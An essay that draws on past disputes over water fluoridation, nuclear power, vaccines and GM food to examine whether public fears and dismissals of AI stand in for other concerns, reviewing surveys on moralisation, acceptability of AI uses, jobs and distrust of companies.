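Most polls about AI cover only a few years, too short a time to see whether public worry follows the evidence or something else. Disputes over water fluoridation, nuclear power, vaccines and genetically modified food lasted for decades, and social scientists studied them closely. In all four, officials and most of the relevant scientists called the technology safe while many people refused to accept it, and researchers suspected that the dispute was about more than safety. Their evidence for this is uneven, and some of them assumed it when they should have tested it.

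### Fluoride in the water

In the 1930s, researchers noticed that people whose drinking water naturally contained fluoride often had stained teeth but few cavities. About one part per million seemed to prevent decay with little staining. On 25 January 1945, workers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding sodium fluoride to the city's water (*Pipe Dreams*, Distillations, 2011). The US Public Health Service planned to compare a few treated cities with untreated ones for ten years, but in 1950, after lobbying by some Wisconsin dentists, it recommended fluoridation nationwide. Mazur's *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (2001) calls this reckless by modern standards. The safety data consisted of crude comparisons between communities and examinations of children in one city after three or four years.

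Opponents of fluoridation said that fluoride was a poison and caused cancer, and that adding it to everyone's water was "mass medication" and a step towards socialism. Some complaints had another cause. Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, report that people in Grand Rapids complained of rashes and weight gain in early January 1945, before the city had added any fluoride. American communities held 1,009 referendums on fluoridation between 1950 and 1967, and voters rejected it in 59% of them.

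Opponents of fluoridation seem to have been wrong about cancer. Mazur reports that in 1993 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than fifty studies and found no credible evidence of a link. The best-known studies that reported one had compared cancer deaths in different cities without adjusting properly for age, so cities with older residents made fluoride look deadly. But fluoride does mottle some people's teeth, and the benefit of fluoridation has shrunk. Early estimates of the reduction in cavities were 50% to 70%, while more recent ones are 18% to 40%, probably because people now also get fluoride from toothpaste and other sources.

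A newer question is whether fluoride lowers children's IQ. *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025) pooled 74 studies, none from the United States and 52 at high risk of bias. Children exposed to more fluoride scored lower on IQ tests. In the studies at low risk of bias, the most exposed children scored 0.19 standard deviations, or about three IQ points, below the least exposed. Many of the children studied drank water with far more fluoride than the 0.7 milligrams per litre that US authorities recommend. Below 1.5 milligrams per litre, the water studies taken together showed no link. The three at low risk of bias still showed one, but with a margin of error so wide that it could easily be zero.

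*Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) found no link between fluoridated water and IQ at sixteen, or mental ability up to age eighty, among 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. The study inferred exposure from where people had lived, because nobody had measured how much fluoride each person took in. Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025) defend their reading of the evidence in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*, so specialists still disagree about low doses. In 2024 a federal judge held that fluoridated water posed an unreasonable risk, though he wrote that this finding "does not conclude with certainty" that it does harm, as Courthouse News reports. What counts as an unreasonable risk is partly a question of values. In *Food & Water Watch v. United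 States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the science, but set his ruling aside because he had waited for a study that both sides had agreed to do without.

### Alienated, confused or simply opposed

Social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s mostly assumed that fluoridation was safe, and asked what was wrong with the people who voted against it. Their favourite answer was the alienation thesis, the idea that people who feel powerless take any chance to strike at those they see as powerful, and that a vote on fluoride gave them one. Researchers found support for it in pamphlets, interviews with leaders of the opposition and attitude surveys. If the thesis is right, fluoride stood in for a feeling of powerlessness, and better dental data would not have satisfied the opponents.

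Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, describes several weaknesses in the thesis that alienation explains opposition to fluoridation. Leaders and their pamphlets are a poor guide to what ordinary voters think, and the surveys were small and measured alienation badly. Alienation also doesn't explain why opinion changed so fast. Polls before a campaign often showed large majorities for fluoridation in towns that went on to vote it down, and people are unlikely to become alienated from society during one campaign.

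In *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal used information from more than 700 cities and found that stable blue-collar cities accepted fluoridation most easily. Middle-class cities, where residents had more say in local government, had more trouble, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a revolt of the powerless. But the finding is about cities and doesn't show who voted which way within them. A small alienated group might find it easier to force a referendum in a city with an open government. The study's firmer result is that much depended on who made the decision. Chadwick and colleagues report the same pattern for 1980 to 1988, when governing bodies that took up fluoridation adopted it about three times in four and voters approved it about one time in three.

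The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky offered a simpler explanation in *Science, Voters, and the Fluoridation Controversy* (1968). Voters heard apparent experts contradict one another. Most couldn't tell that the American Dental Association carried more authority than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition, so they chose what looked like the safe course and voted no. If Sapolsky was right, these voters were worried about safety, as they said, rather than acting on a hidden grievance, and had misjudged the balance of expert opinion. His account explains the late swing in opinion, but not why campaigners kept returning to fluoride for decades while similar campaigns against pasteurised milk faded away.

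Voters may also have understood the question well enough and cared about something other than teeth. *Public Finds Conflicts in Fluoridation Vote*, a 1969 Washington Post column, argued that the vote was also "an expression of political philosophy". The columnist supported fluoridation but thought that many people would hesitate to impose it on a neighbour, however far-fetched the neighbour's objections. The column proposed adding fluoride only in alternate weeks, on a published schedule, so that objectors could store water from the other weeks. Martin makes the related point that someone who thinks harm unlikely can still reasonably vote no, because anyone who wants fluoride can take tablets. Such a voter objects to compulsion itself, so her stated concern is not a proxy for another.

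Martin goes further and treats scientific findings as partly a product of social negotiation. A reviewer on SHiPS, a resource site for science teachers, objects that Martin's later book does not clearly separate the question of whether a town should fluoridate its water, which depends partly on values, from the question of whether fluoride causes cancer, which does not.

The timing of the dispute over fluoridation is better evidence that larger worries fed it. Mazur found that opposition peaked in the early 1950s and in 1964, when fear of communism ran high, and again around 1970, when the new environmental movement was warning about traces of mercury and the pesticide DDT. Chadwick and colleagues describe how the accusations also changed, from a communist plot in the 1950s to a toxic pollutant in the 1960s and 1970s, a cause of wrinkles in the 1980s and a threat to the immune system in the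 1990s, when people feared AIDS. This account relies heavily on authors who campaigned for fluoridation, but the evidence about fluoride alone can't easily explain these shifts. Mazur also observes that several countries add fluoride to table salt, which people can choose not to buy, and that this seems to provoke less dissent, as we would expect if many objectors minded the compulsion more than the fluoride.

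### Nuclear power and central authority

Supporters of nuclear power claimed that a serious accident was extremely unlikely. The Rasmussen report, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. An official review in 1978 concluded that the report had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Even counting the later disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear power has killed far fewer people for each unit of electricity than coal, whose smoke kills people every year. The industry's record in ordinary years was good, but it was too confident in its forecasts of rare disasters.

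The American sociologist Dorothy Nelkin found that critics were also arguing about who should decide. In *The Political Impact of Technical Expertise* (1975), she compared a dispute over a nuclear plant on Cayuga Lake, in New York state, with one over a new runway at Boston's airport. Each side recruited its own experts, and people tended to accept technical advice when it supported the position they already held. In *The Atom Besieged* (1981), she and Michael Pollak studied the anti-nuclear movements in France and West Germany, where many activists objected to a centralised state and a technical elite that made large decisions without them.

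In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), the British sociologist of science Brian Wynne argued that official procedures can turn that objection into a claim about safety. His example was the 1977 public inquiry, led by a judge, into a plan to reprocess spent nuclear fuel at Windscale, on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England. In Wynne's account, the inquiry treated the dispute as a list of factual questions with correct answers. People who doubted the industry's honesty, or who disliked the kind of society that would have to guard plutonium, could get a hearing only by arguing about radiation doses and leaks. The judge then found their technical arguments weak. Wynne had taken part in the inquiry on the objectors' side, so he was not neutral, but if he was right, people raise some proxy concerns because official procedures leave no room for their actual objections.

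Other critics objected openly on political grounds. The physicist Amory Lovins wrote in the 1970s that nuclear power would be unattractive even if it were safe, clean and cheap, because of the political order it would bring. Evidence about safety can't answer that argument. Concerns about both safety and politics may have influenced Germany, which closed all its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. An opinion article in IPS Journal attributes the closure to public opposition after the accident, but an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002.

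### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

*Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne's best-known study, draws on long interviews with sheep farmers in the hills near Sellafield, formerly called Windscale. In early May 1986, about a week after the explosion at Chernobyl, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium out of the passing cloud and onto the Cumbrian fells. Officials said at first that the caesium would do no harm. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for what it said would be three weeks. Hill farmers could have coped with a ban that short, because they earn much of their living by selling lambs in late summer and autumn. A month later the government extended the ban indefinitely, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

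A sheep gets rid of half the caesium in its body in about three weeks, and the scientists wrongly expected it to take in little more, because caesium binds tightly to clay and stays out of the grass. They based that expectation on work on clay soils, but the fells are largely acid peat, where caesium remains mobile. Plants kept taking it up through their roots, and the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers also saw that officials knew little about their work. Officials advised them to graze the sheep on the less contaminated grass in the valleys, which the farmers needed to save for winter feed. Another adviser suggested feeding the animals straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would hardly touch. To test whether a clay mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium, scientists spread it on fenced plots and kept sheep inside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell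 would lose condition behind a fence, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists did not take this advice, and they later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. When officials measured the sheep, the farmers saw that the readings varied with how they held the counter, yet they recorded a firm pass or fail.

Farmers also asked whether the caesium came from Chernobyl. The worst-affected area was close to Sellafield, where a fire in 1957 had released radioactive material and the authorities had poured away milk from the surrounding farms for weeks. Officials ruled out Sellafield, saying that the ratio between two forms of caesium identified the Chernobyl fallout. Farmers wanted to see measurements of the fells from before 1986, but few were available. Scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and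 the 1957 fire, so the officials had been wrong, as had the farmers who blamed Sellafield alone.

Many of the farmers had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and all of them needed the officials' certificates to sell their sheep. They followed the rules while doubting the people who made them, so their behaviour alone would have made them seem trusting. Wynne called this "as if" trust, meaning that people who know they depend on expert institutions behave as if they trusted them (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019, *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*).

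The farmers' distrust did come partly from older grievances about secrecy at Sellafield and about outsiders who didn't respect hill farming. But they had also watched experts get things wrong, so their distrust was partly a judgement about how reliable the experts were. It is less clear how far this applies to other disputes. Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that the farmers were themselves experts, with long practical knowledge of sheep and fells but no formal qualifications. If so, the case is a reason to listen to people with relevant experience, and gives less support to the doubts of people without it.

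### Vaccines and trust

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London hospital, and his colleagues published a report in *The Lancet* on twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. Parents or doctors of eight of the children had linked the problems to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a connection, but he told journalists that he favoured separate vaccines until the question was settled. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles came back.

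Later research found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The largest study, which Danish researchers published in 2019, followed about 657,000 children and found autism no more common among vaccinated children. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that a lawyer preparing to sue the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, and that Wakefield's paper misdescribed the children in his study. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

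Many parents had never read the paper, and their worries were often more personal. In *Vaccine Anxieties* (2007), the anthropologists Melissa Leach and James Fairhead reported on their work with parents in Brighton, England, and in West Africa. The Brighton mothers talked about their own child's birth, allergies and family history, and wondered whether a vaccine that was safe on average was safe for this child, which a national average can't show. The government had also lost credibility shortly before. For years ministers had assured the public that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease", or BSE, was safe, and in 1996 they admitted that it had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people.

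In *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that hesitancy reflects a failure of trust between the public and the institutions responsible for vaccines. She rejects the common explanations that hesitant parents are ignorant, reason badly or have turned against science. Hesitant people point to drug companies that profit from the research, past abuse of minority patients and doctors who dismiss their questions. If they are right to distrust these institutions, more leaflets about vaccine safety will do little, and the institutions have to change how they behave. Goldenberg bases this conclusion on her analysis of other people's research, including experiments in which facts about vaccines changed few decisions.

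IPS Journal reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, where the share of people who call childhood vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The article attributes the fall mainly to declining trust in institutions and says that opinions on vaccines also came to reflect party loyalty after the Covid-19 pandemic. But doubts about vaccines could also have reduced trust in institutions, since someone who comes to believe that vaccines are dangerous will also stop trusting the agencies that recommend them. Advisers to the World Health Organization also attribute low uptake to complacency about diseases that people no longer see and the inconvenience of getting to a clinic. The parents who lost trust in the health service trusted Wakefield instead, and knowing more about his methods might have prevented that.

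### Genetically modified food

Farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Opponents said that the food could poison people or cause allergies, and that the new genes would spread to wild plants. In 2016, after reviewing some 900 publications, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that GM crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. About 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science called GM food safe, IPS Journal reports, while 37% of Americans agreed in 2014 and 27% in 2020. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2020 question let people say that they didn't know enough, and about a third did.

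Two research teams used different methods to study the concerns behind arguments about GM safety, and they reached different conclusions. Claire Marris, who had led the Norwich survey on cultural theory, worked with Wynne and others on *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). They held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants asked why anyone needed GM food, who would profit, who had decided to sell it before telling the public, and who would take responsibility if something went wrong. They did not ask for a guarantee of zero risk. Many cited BSE as a case in which the authorities had been certain and wrong. Focus groups can reveal concerns that questionnaire writers haven't thought of, but they can't show how common each concern is.

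In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and income. They asked whether people opposed genetic modification, and whether it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. Of the respondents, 64% opposed it, and 71% of those opponents (45% of the whole sample) wanted it prohibited whatever the consequences. The researchers called these people absolutists.

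The absolutists' answers show consequence insensitivity, which means opposing something even on the assumption that it is safe and beneficial. This is a sign of moralisation, the habit of treating something as right or wrong in itself rather than weighing its costs and benefits. The absolutists also felt more disgust than other people at the idea of eating GM food, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers accounted for how people rated the risks and benefits.

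However, people can tick a box that says "no matter what" without considering exceptions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who called a value absolute often backed down when asked to think of exceptions. Some respondents may also have been unable to imagine that GM food is safe, and answered as if it were not. Edward Royzman and colleagues later asked whether the absolutism came from disgust or fear, and an absolutist who is afraid may be worried about harm after all. Scott and colleagues probably overestimated how many Americans would refuse GM food under any circumstances, but even a much smaller share would be a large group whose minds no safety study could change.

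### The deficit model and its defenders

Scientists and officials had long believed that people object to a technology because they lack facts, and will accept it once they have them. Critics came to call this the deficit model. In 2000, after scandals that included BSE, a committee of the British House of Lords declared a crisis of trust in science. Toreini and colleagues write that the response was to teach the public more science. They report that researchers now widely reject this approach because people judge scientific claims in light of their own experience and ideology and don't simply absorb them.

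Several findings had weakened the deficit model. In Cumbria, the experts also lacked relevant knowledge. In the American climate survey by Kahan and his colleagues, the most knowledgeable people were the most divided. In a British survey, Geoffrey Evans and John Durant (1995) found that people who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to morally contentious work, such as research on human embryos.

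Researchers also sometimes built the answer they wanted into the test of knowledge. Martin describes a 1977 study in Massachusetts that gave people twelve statements about fluoridation and concluded that its opponents were misinformed. One of the "correct" answers was that fluoridation could cut children's cavities by 50% to 60%. That matched the studies of the time, but respondents who doubted it were closer to current estimates than those who agreed.

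Defenders of the model reply that its critics went too far. Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes Across Cultures* (2008). People who knew more science had slightly more positive attitudes towards it, and the link held in most places after allowing for other differences between people. It varied more between technologies than between countries. On GM food, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. These findings are correlations, and people who like science may simply learn more of it. But when Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students the science behind GM food over five weeks, the students became more favourable to it.

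Knowledge therefore seems to have a modest effect, probably strongest when someone's objection rests on a factual mistake. Knowing how few dentists opposed fluoridation would have helped Sapolsky's confused voters, but it would not have swayed a neighbour who objected to compulsory treatment. A Cumbrian farmer, meanwhile, knew things that the scientists did not.

### How AI differs

The concerns researchers found beneath these four disputes overlap a good deal: who decides, who profits, whether anyone can opt out, and whether the people giving assurances have been honest before. Researchers found these concerns most easily in activists, pamphlets and focus groups, and had more trouble showing how many ordinary opponents shared them. They also mostly studied the opponents. Martin notes that almost nobody studied the psychology of fluoridation's promoters, because social scientists saw nothing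 there to explain.

The dispute over AI differs from these earlier ones mainly in the state of expert opinion. People who think specialists are divided over whether AI could kill everyone are right, whereas a voter in 1960 who thought dentists were evenly split over fluoride was wrong. The deficit model assumes that the public lacks facts that experts agree on, and experts have no such agreement on this question. Dental associations, the nuclear industry and vaccine makers also vouched for the technologies they promoted, while some of the people who build AI say it may be catastrophic. Distrust of the industry therefore need not make people fear AI.

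The dispute over AI risk also differs from the earlier ones in the evidence available. Danish researchers could test the claim that the vaccine caused autism by following children who had received it and children who had not, but nobody can compare many worlds with and without advanced AI. Nuclear power is the closest of the four earlier disputes, because it was also about the chance of a rare disaster. Even there, engineers could count failed valves and pumps, and after 1979 they had real accidents to study. Some claims about AI, such as the claim that a hiring program discriminates, can be tested much as the vaccine claim was, and the older disputes are a better guide to those.

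Researchers can still ask opponents of AI the question that Scott and colleagues asked about GM food, to see who would stay opposed if they assumed AI was safe. The answers will be harder to interpret, because some leading AI researchers would agree with a respondent who rejects that assumption, whereas most scientists would have disagreed with a GM opponent who did.

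## What do fears and dismissals of AI stand in for?

Psychologists have asked Americans whether they would still oppose AI if its benefits were great and its risks small, a question Scott and her colleagues had earlier asked about GM food. Most opponents of AI said they would. Their stated fears may therefore stand in for something else. Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so they have to look for evidence of them in what people say and do.

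### How to recognise a proxy concern

The most obvious sign that a view about AI stands in for something else is that it outlasts the reason given for it. Suppose a man opposes AI tutors in schools because they get facts wrong. The school shows him figures on a tutor that makes fewer mistakes than the teachers, and he accepts them but remains just as opposed. Mistakes can't have been his main objection. But people often have several reasons and mention only the first that comes to mind, so his other objections may also be about tutors. He may also privately doubt the figures he says he accepts.

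People may also swap one reason for another. If a critic switches his objection from AI's factual errors to its electricity use and then to lazy pupils, he probably reached his conclusion before he found his reasons. But a well-informed opponent can also have many objections, and they may all be sound. If they are her real reasons, she should become a little less opposed when she has to give one up, while someone who is only collecting reasons will stay just as opposed.

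A worry about AI can spread across uses that have little in common. Someone who dislikes AI poems, AI judges and AI weather forecasts equally is probably reacting to AI as such. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, shows how to test for this. The researchers began with weapons that kill without human control, which many people reject on principle, and asked whether that rejection carries over to other military uses of AI. They measured the rejection by agreement with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. They acknowledge that these statements don't capture objections that depend on results, such as the number of civilians killed. A worry that spreads may still have a sensible common cause, such as a belief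 that the same few firms supply all the systems.

Finally, a worry may rise and fall with things that have nothing to do with AI. If people think AI more dangerous after the other party wins an election, without learning anything new about it, their worry comes from politics. The best way to show this is to follow the same people over time or change the outside factor in an experiment, and a single survey is much weaker evidence. It's also easy to misjudge what is irrelevant. The Cumbrian farmers' memories of the 1957 fire at Sellafield looked like an old grudge, but some of the caesium on the fells did come from that fire.

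A worry that fits all four descriptions is very probably a proxy, whereas any one of them alone can have an innocent explanation.

### Moral opposition to AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar, Jason Plaks and colleagues, looks for several of these traces in four studies. Inbar had also worked on the GM food survey. The team proposes that moralisation explains why some people resist AI even when it would help them.

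The team first measured the moral language in headlines from a large collection of American media texts covering 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralised as headlines about GM food and vaccines. Across all 69,890 headlines, AI ranked slightly above both, according to a summary by Inzlicht that Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* reposted in March 2026. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines are evidence about journalists more than about the public, and a headline about criminals who clone a grandmother's voice will use moral language even if its writer has no objection to AI.

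The next three studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about their attitudes to several applications of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The team looked for three marks of moral conviction, taken from the GM food research. The first is consequence insensitivity, which means wanting a ban "no matter how great the benefits", as some opponents of GM food said they did. The second is quantity insensitivity, which means thinking that a small amount of something is as wrong as twice that amount. The third is universalism, which means thinking that something would be wrong even in a country where everybody approved of it.

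Absolute opposition to AI is rare for some uses and common for others. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI, depending on the application, and most of the opponents showed all three marks. If "most" means more than half, people who rejected an application whatever its consequences made up 3% to 6% of the sample for the least opposed use and 22% to 44% for the most opposed. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht wrote that the moralisers are a minority, however loud they are.

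The team then asked whether people have a separate opinion about each use of AI or one opinion about AI in general. They used structural equation modelling, which compares how well different hidden causes would account for the pattern of answers. A single hidden cause, or latent factor, fitted best. In this model, a person's opposition to each use is their general score multiplied by a weight, plus a remainder specific to that use. If the weight were 0.7 for every use (an invented figure), the general score would explain 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the variation in people's views of each one. The rest would come from other things, including what they thought of that particular use. So a single factor can describe people's attitudes best and still leave part of them unexplained.

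Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues read the factor as a general moral sentiment. They also found that moralisers usually defended their opposition in practical terms. Inzlicht concluded that someone who offers three reasons against AI, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling and not thinking. That is possible, but the surveys didn't test anyone's reasons. An opponent who says that AI lawyers invent court cases may be rationalising, or that may be her actual worry. A single factor could also reflect distrust of the companies, a gloomy view of technology, or the affect heuristic, none of which has to be moral.

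In the last study, the researchers gave participants from two of the surveys a grading task in which using AI would be to their advantage, 75 days after the survey for one group and 573 days after for the other. The more someone had moralised AI in the survey, the less they used it. An increase of one standard deviation in moralisation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than five in six people do, was associated with 42% less use.

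This is the strongest part of the study because people reported their attitudes before the task and gave something up by refusing to use AI. It shows that they meant their survey answers. It doesn't show that morality caused the refusals, since people who only think AI is unreliable would also have opposed it in the survey and avoided it in the task. Refusing to use AI for grading is also quite different from believing that it endangers humanity.

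Earlier versions of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* help show how firm each finding is. A two-study version stated that most participants do not oppose using AI. In another early version, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI but not for the fourth application, which seems to have been chatbots. We would expect this if people judge a familiar, general-purpose tool more by what it does for them. The same version concluded that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape the reasons people give afterwards, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that. The later conclusion, that resistance is "partly moral", is easier to defend.

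### Objections to the "no matter what" question

Answers that seem to show moral conviction are much weaker evidence of it if people misunderstood the question about consequences. Edward Royzman and colleagues tested this for GM food in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*. Across five studies, most people who seemed absolutist either hadn't understood the question or couldn't give a valid answer, for instance because they couldn't set aside their belief that the food was unsafe. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out those who couldn't answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, a majority were willing to welcome it.

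The philosopher Dan Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence*, accepts that people may mean it when they tick the absolutist box, but disputes what their answer shows. The wording "No matter how great the benefits" leaves out who gets them. Someone may oppose a technology because large companies take the gains while consumers and small farmers bear the risks, and larger gains wouldn't satisfy her. Someone else may object that industry decided without asking the public. Both could tick the box, and both could change their minds if the facts about ownership or decision-making changed. Hicks also objects that the researchers tested only opponents, although some supporters of GM food may be just as absolute.

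His objection applies with more force to AI, because ownership and control are so prominent in that debate. A respondent who would ban AI companions whatever their benefits may hold that a firm should never profit from somebody's loneliness, a moral view with reasons behind it. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin write only that opponents "profess" to be insensitive to consequences. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, they also reported that the opposition gives way specifically to moral counter-arguments. So some people who say that nothing would change their minds can be persuaded by a moral argument.

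Researchers could easily apply Royzman's method to AI. They could describe an AI lawyer that makes fewer errors than human lawyers, costs little and belongs to a public body, check that respondents accept each part of the description, and then ask whether the AI lawyer should be legal. Anyone who still wanted a ban would be a much better example of consequence insensitivity than someone who ticked a box.

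### Why some uses of AI are more acceptable than others

People accept some uses of AI far more than others, so opposition to AI is not only a general sentiment. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans on a hundred uses. Each participant saw twelve, either personal uses or uses by organisations. They ticked which of five qualities applied to each use (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability) and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant was rated most acceptable, at 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons least, at 1.31.

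The share of people who ticked each quality predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between the hundred uses. To avoid flattering their model, the researchers predicted each use from a version of it that they had fitted to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so the remaining qualities added a good deal that a pure calculation of costs and benefits would miss. The importance of the five also depended on who was using the AI:

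| If everyone, and not nobody, ticked that the use ... | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| is risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| benefits someone | +2.72 | +1.05 |
| is dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| is unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| reduces accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 |

The numbers are points on the seven-point scale, with the other qualities held constant. For example, if half the participants rather than a tenth call an organisation's use dishonest, its acceptability falls by 0.4 × 2.27, or about 0.9 points. Lost accountability makes almost no difference when someone uses AI privately, but a clear difference when an organisation does. People seem to be asking who answers for the decision, which is a reasonable question about power.

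One weakness is that the same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so someone who already disliked a use could tick every bad quality to match. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by averaging the views of those who found a use acceptable with those of people who did not, which removes the effect of the dislike. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, roughly half as much as before. The two groups agreed fairly well about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but barely at all about which were beneficial (0.20). Some arguments about the danger of AI may therefore be about whether it is useful.

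This study and the moralisation study are compatible because they explain different things. Eriksson's team asked why some uses of AI are more acceptable than others, while Oldemburgo de Mello's team asked why some people are more opposed than others. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so the five qualities explain about a third of all variation in ratings (0.914 × 0.367). The rest depends on the person, their reaction to the particular use, and chance. Someone with a general distaste for AI can still find an AI that sorts invoices much less objectionable than one that sentences criminals.

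### Jobs

Many people first suspect that talk of AI's dangers is really about jobs. In the Ipsos poll of October 2026, twice as many Americans saw a high risk of mass job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that their campaign messages about jobs did much better than those about extinction. They suggest psychological reasons for this, namely that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and have nothing in their own lives that gives them a picture of extinction. If so, people may believe in both dangers but find one easier to act on.

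People have little reason to disguise a worry about work, because it is respectable. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and said openly that they feared for their pay and credits. They won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating a machine's text as a writer's work. People are more likely to disguise a job worry when it sounds selfish. A radiologist who says AI puts patients at risk may be thinking partly of her salary, but she may also know more than anyone else in the hospital about how the software fails.

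To show that job worries drive fears about safety, researchers would need to find that people whose work is easiest to automate also think AI is more likely to escape human control, and that the link remains after accounting for education and familiarity with the technology. The polls in this debate mostly report each worry separately, so they can't show whether one drives the other.

### Concentrated wealth and power

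The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a well-known version of the proxy explanation in a 2021 interview with the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein. He said most fears about AI, and about technology generally, are best understood as fears about capitalism, because people are afraid of how companies will use technology against them. He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with secure health care, child care and perhaps a basic income.

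In an earlier essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Chiang applied the idea to technology executives. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that modern companies already pursue one goal regardless of the harm to everyone else. He argued that rich men imagine a ruthless machine because they know ruthless competition from experience.

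Part of Chiang's claim is testable, and the evidence is mixed. If insecurity under capitalism drives the fear, worry should be greatest where markets are strong and welfare states weak. The United States fits this pattern, but South Korea spends much less on social protection than most rich countries and yet had the lowest share of worried people in Pew's 25-country survey. People also fear things that states do, not only companies. Germans in the Aachen study gave some of their highest risk scores to AI that supervises private life and AI that determines warfare.

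Calling fear of AI a proxy for fear of capitalism also has a problem. Many researchers who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously argue that competition between companies is one cause of the danger, because a firm that stops to test its system loses ground to one that doesn't. Their worry about capitalism is one of their reasons for worrying about AI. Chiang's explanation works better for someone who would not worry about the same system, with the same safety record, if it were publicly owned.

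### Distrust of companies

People can distrust AI companies without objecting to markets, but this distrust can't fully explain the public's fear of AI, because experts share it. To explain that fear, people often cite the 74% of Americans who had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and so did 55% of the AI experts. Despite this similar distrust, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

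Distrust may still matter more to laypeople, who can't examine a system for themselves. To measure its effect, pollsters could describe the same AI system to everyone, tell some people that it comes from a university hospital and others that it comes from a large technology company, and compare how dangerous the two groups think it is.

### Human distinctiveness

Some people may object to AI because it threatens the idea that human beings are special. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* (2023) describes research by Zoe Purcell and Jean-François Bonnefon on systems that score a person's moral character. In one study, 506 Americans rated how acceptable such scoring would be and how well it would work. They expected AI to have trouble with unusual moral profiles and, believing their own were unusual, expected it to misjudge them. Purcell and Bonnefon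 concluded that people may have little interest in moral scoring even as it becomes more accurate.

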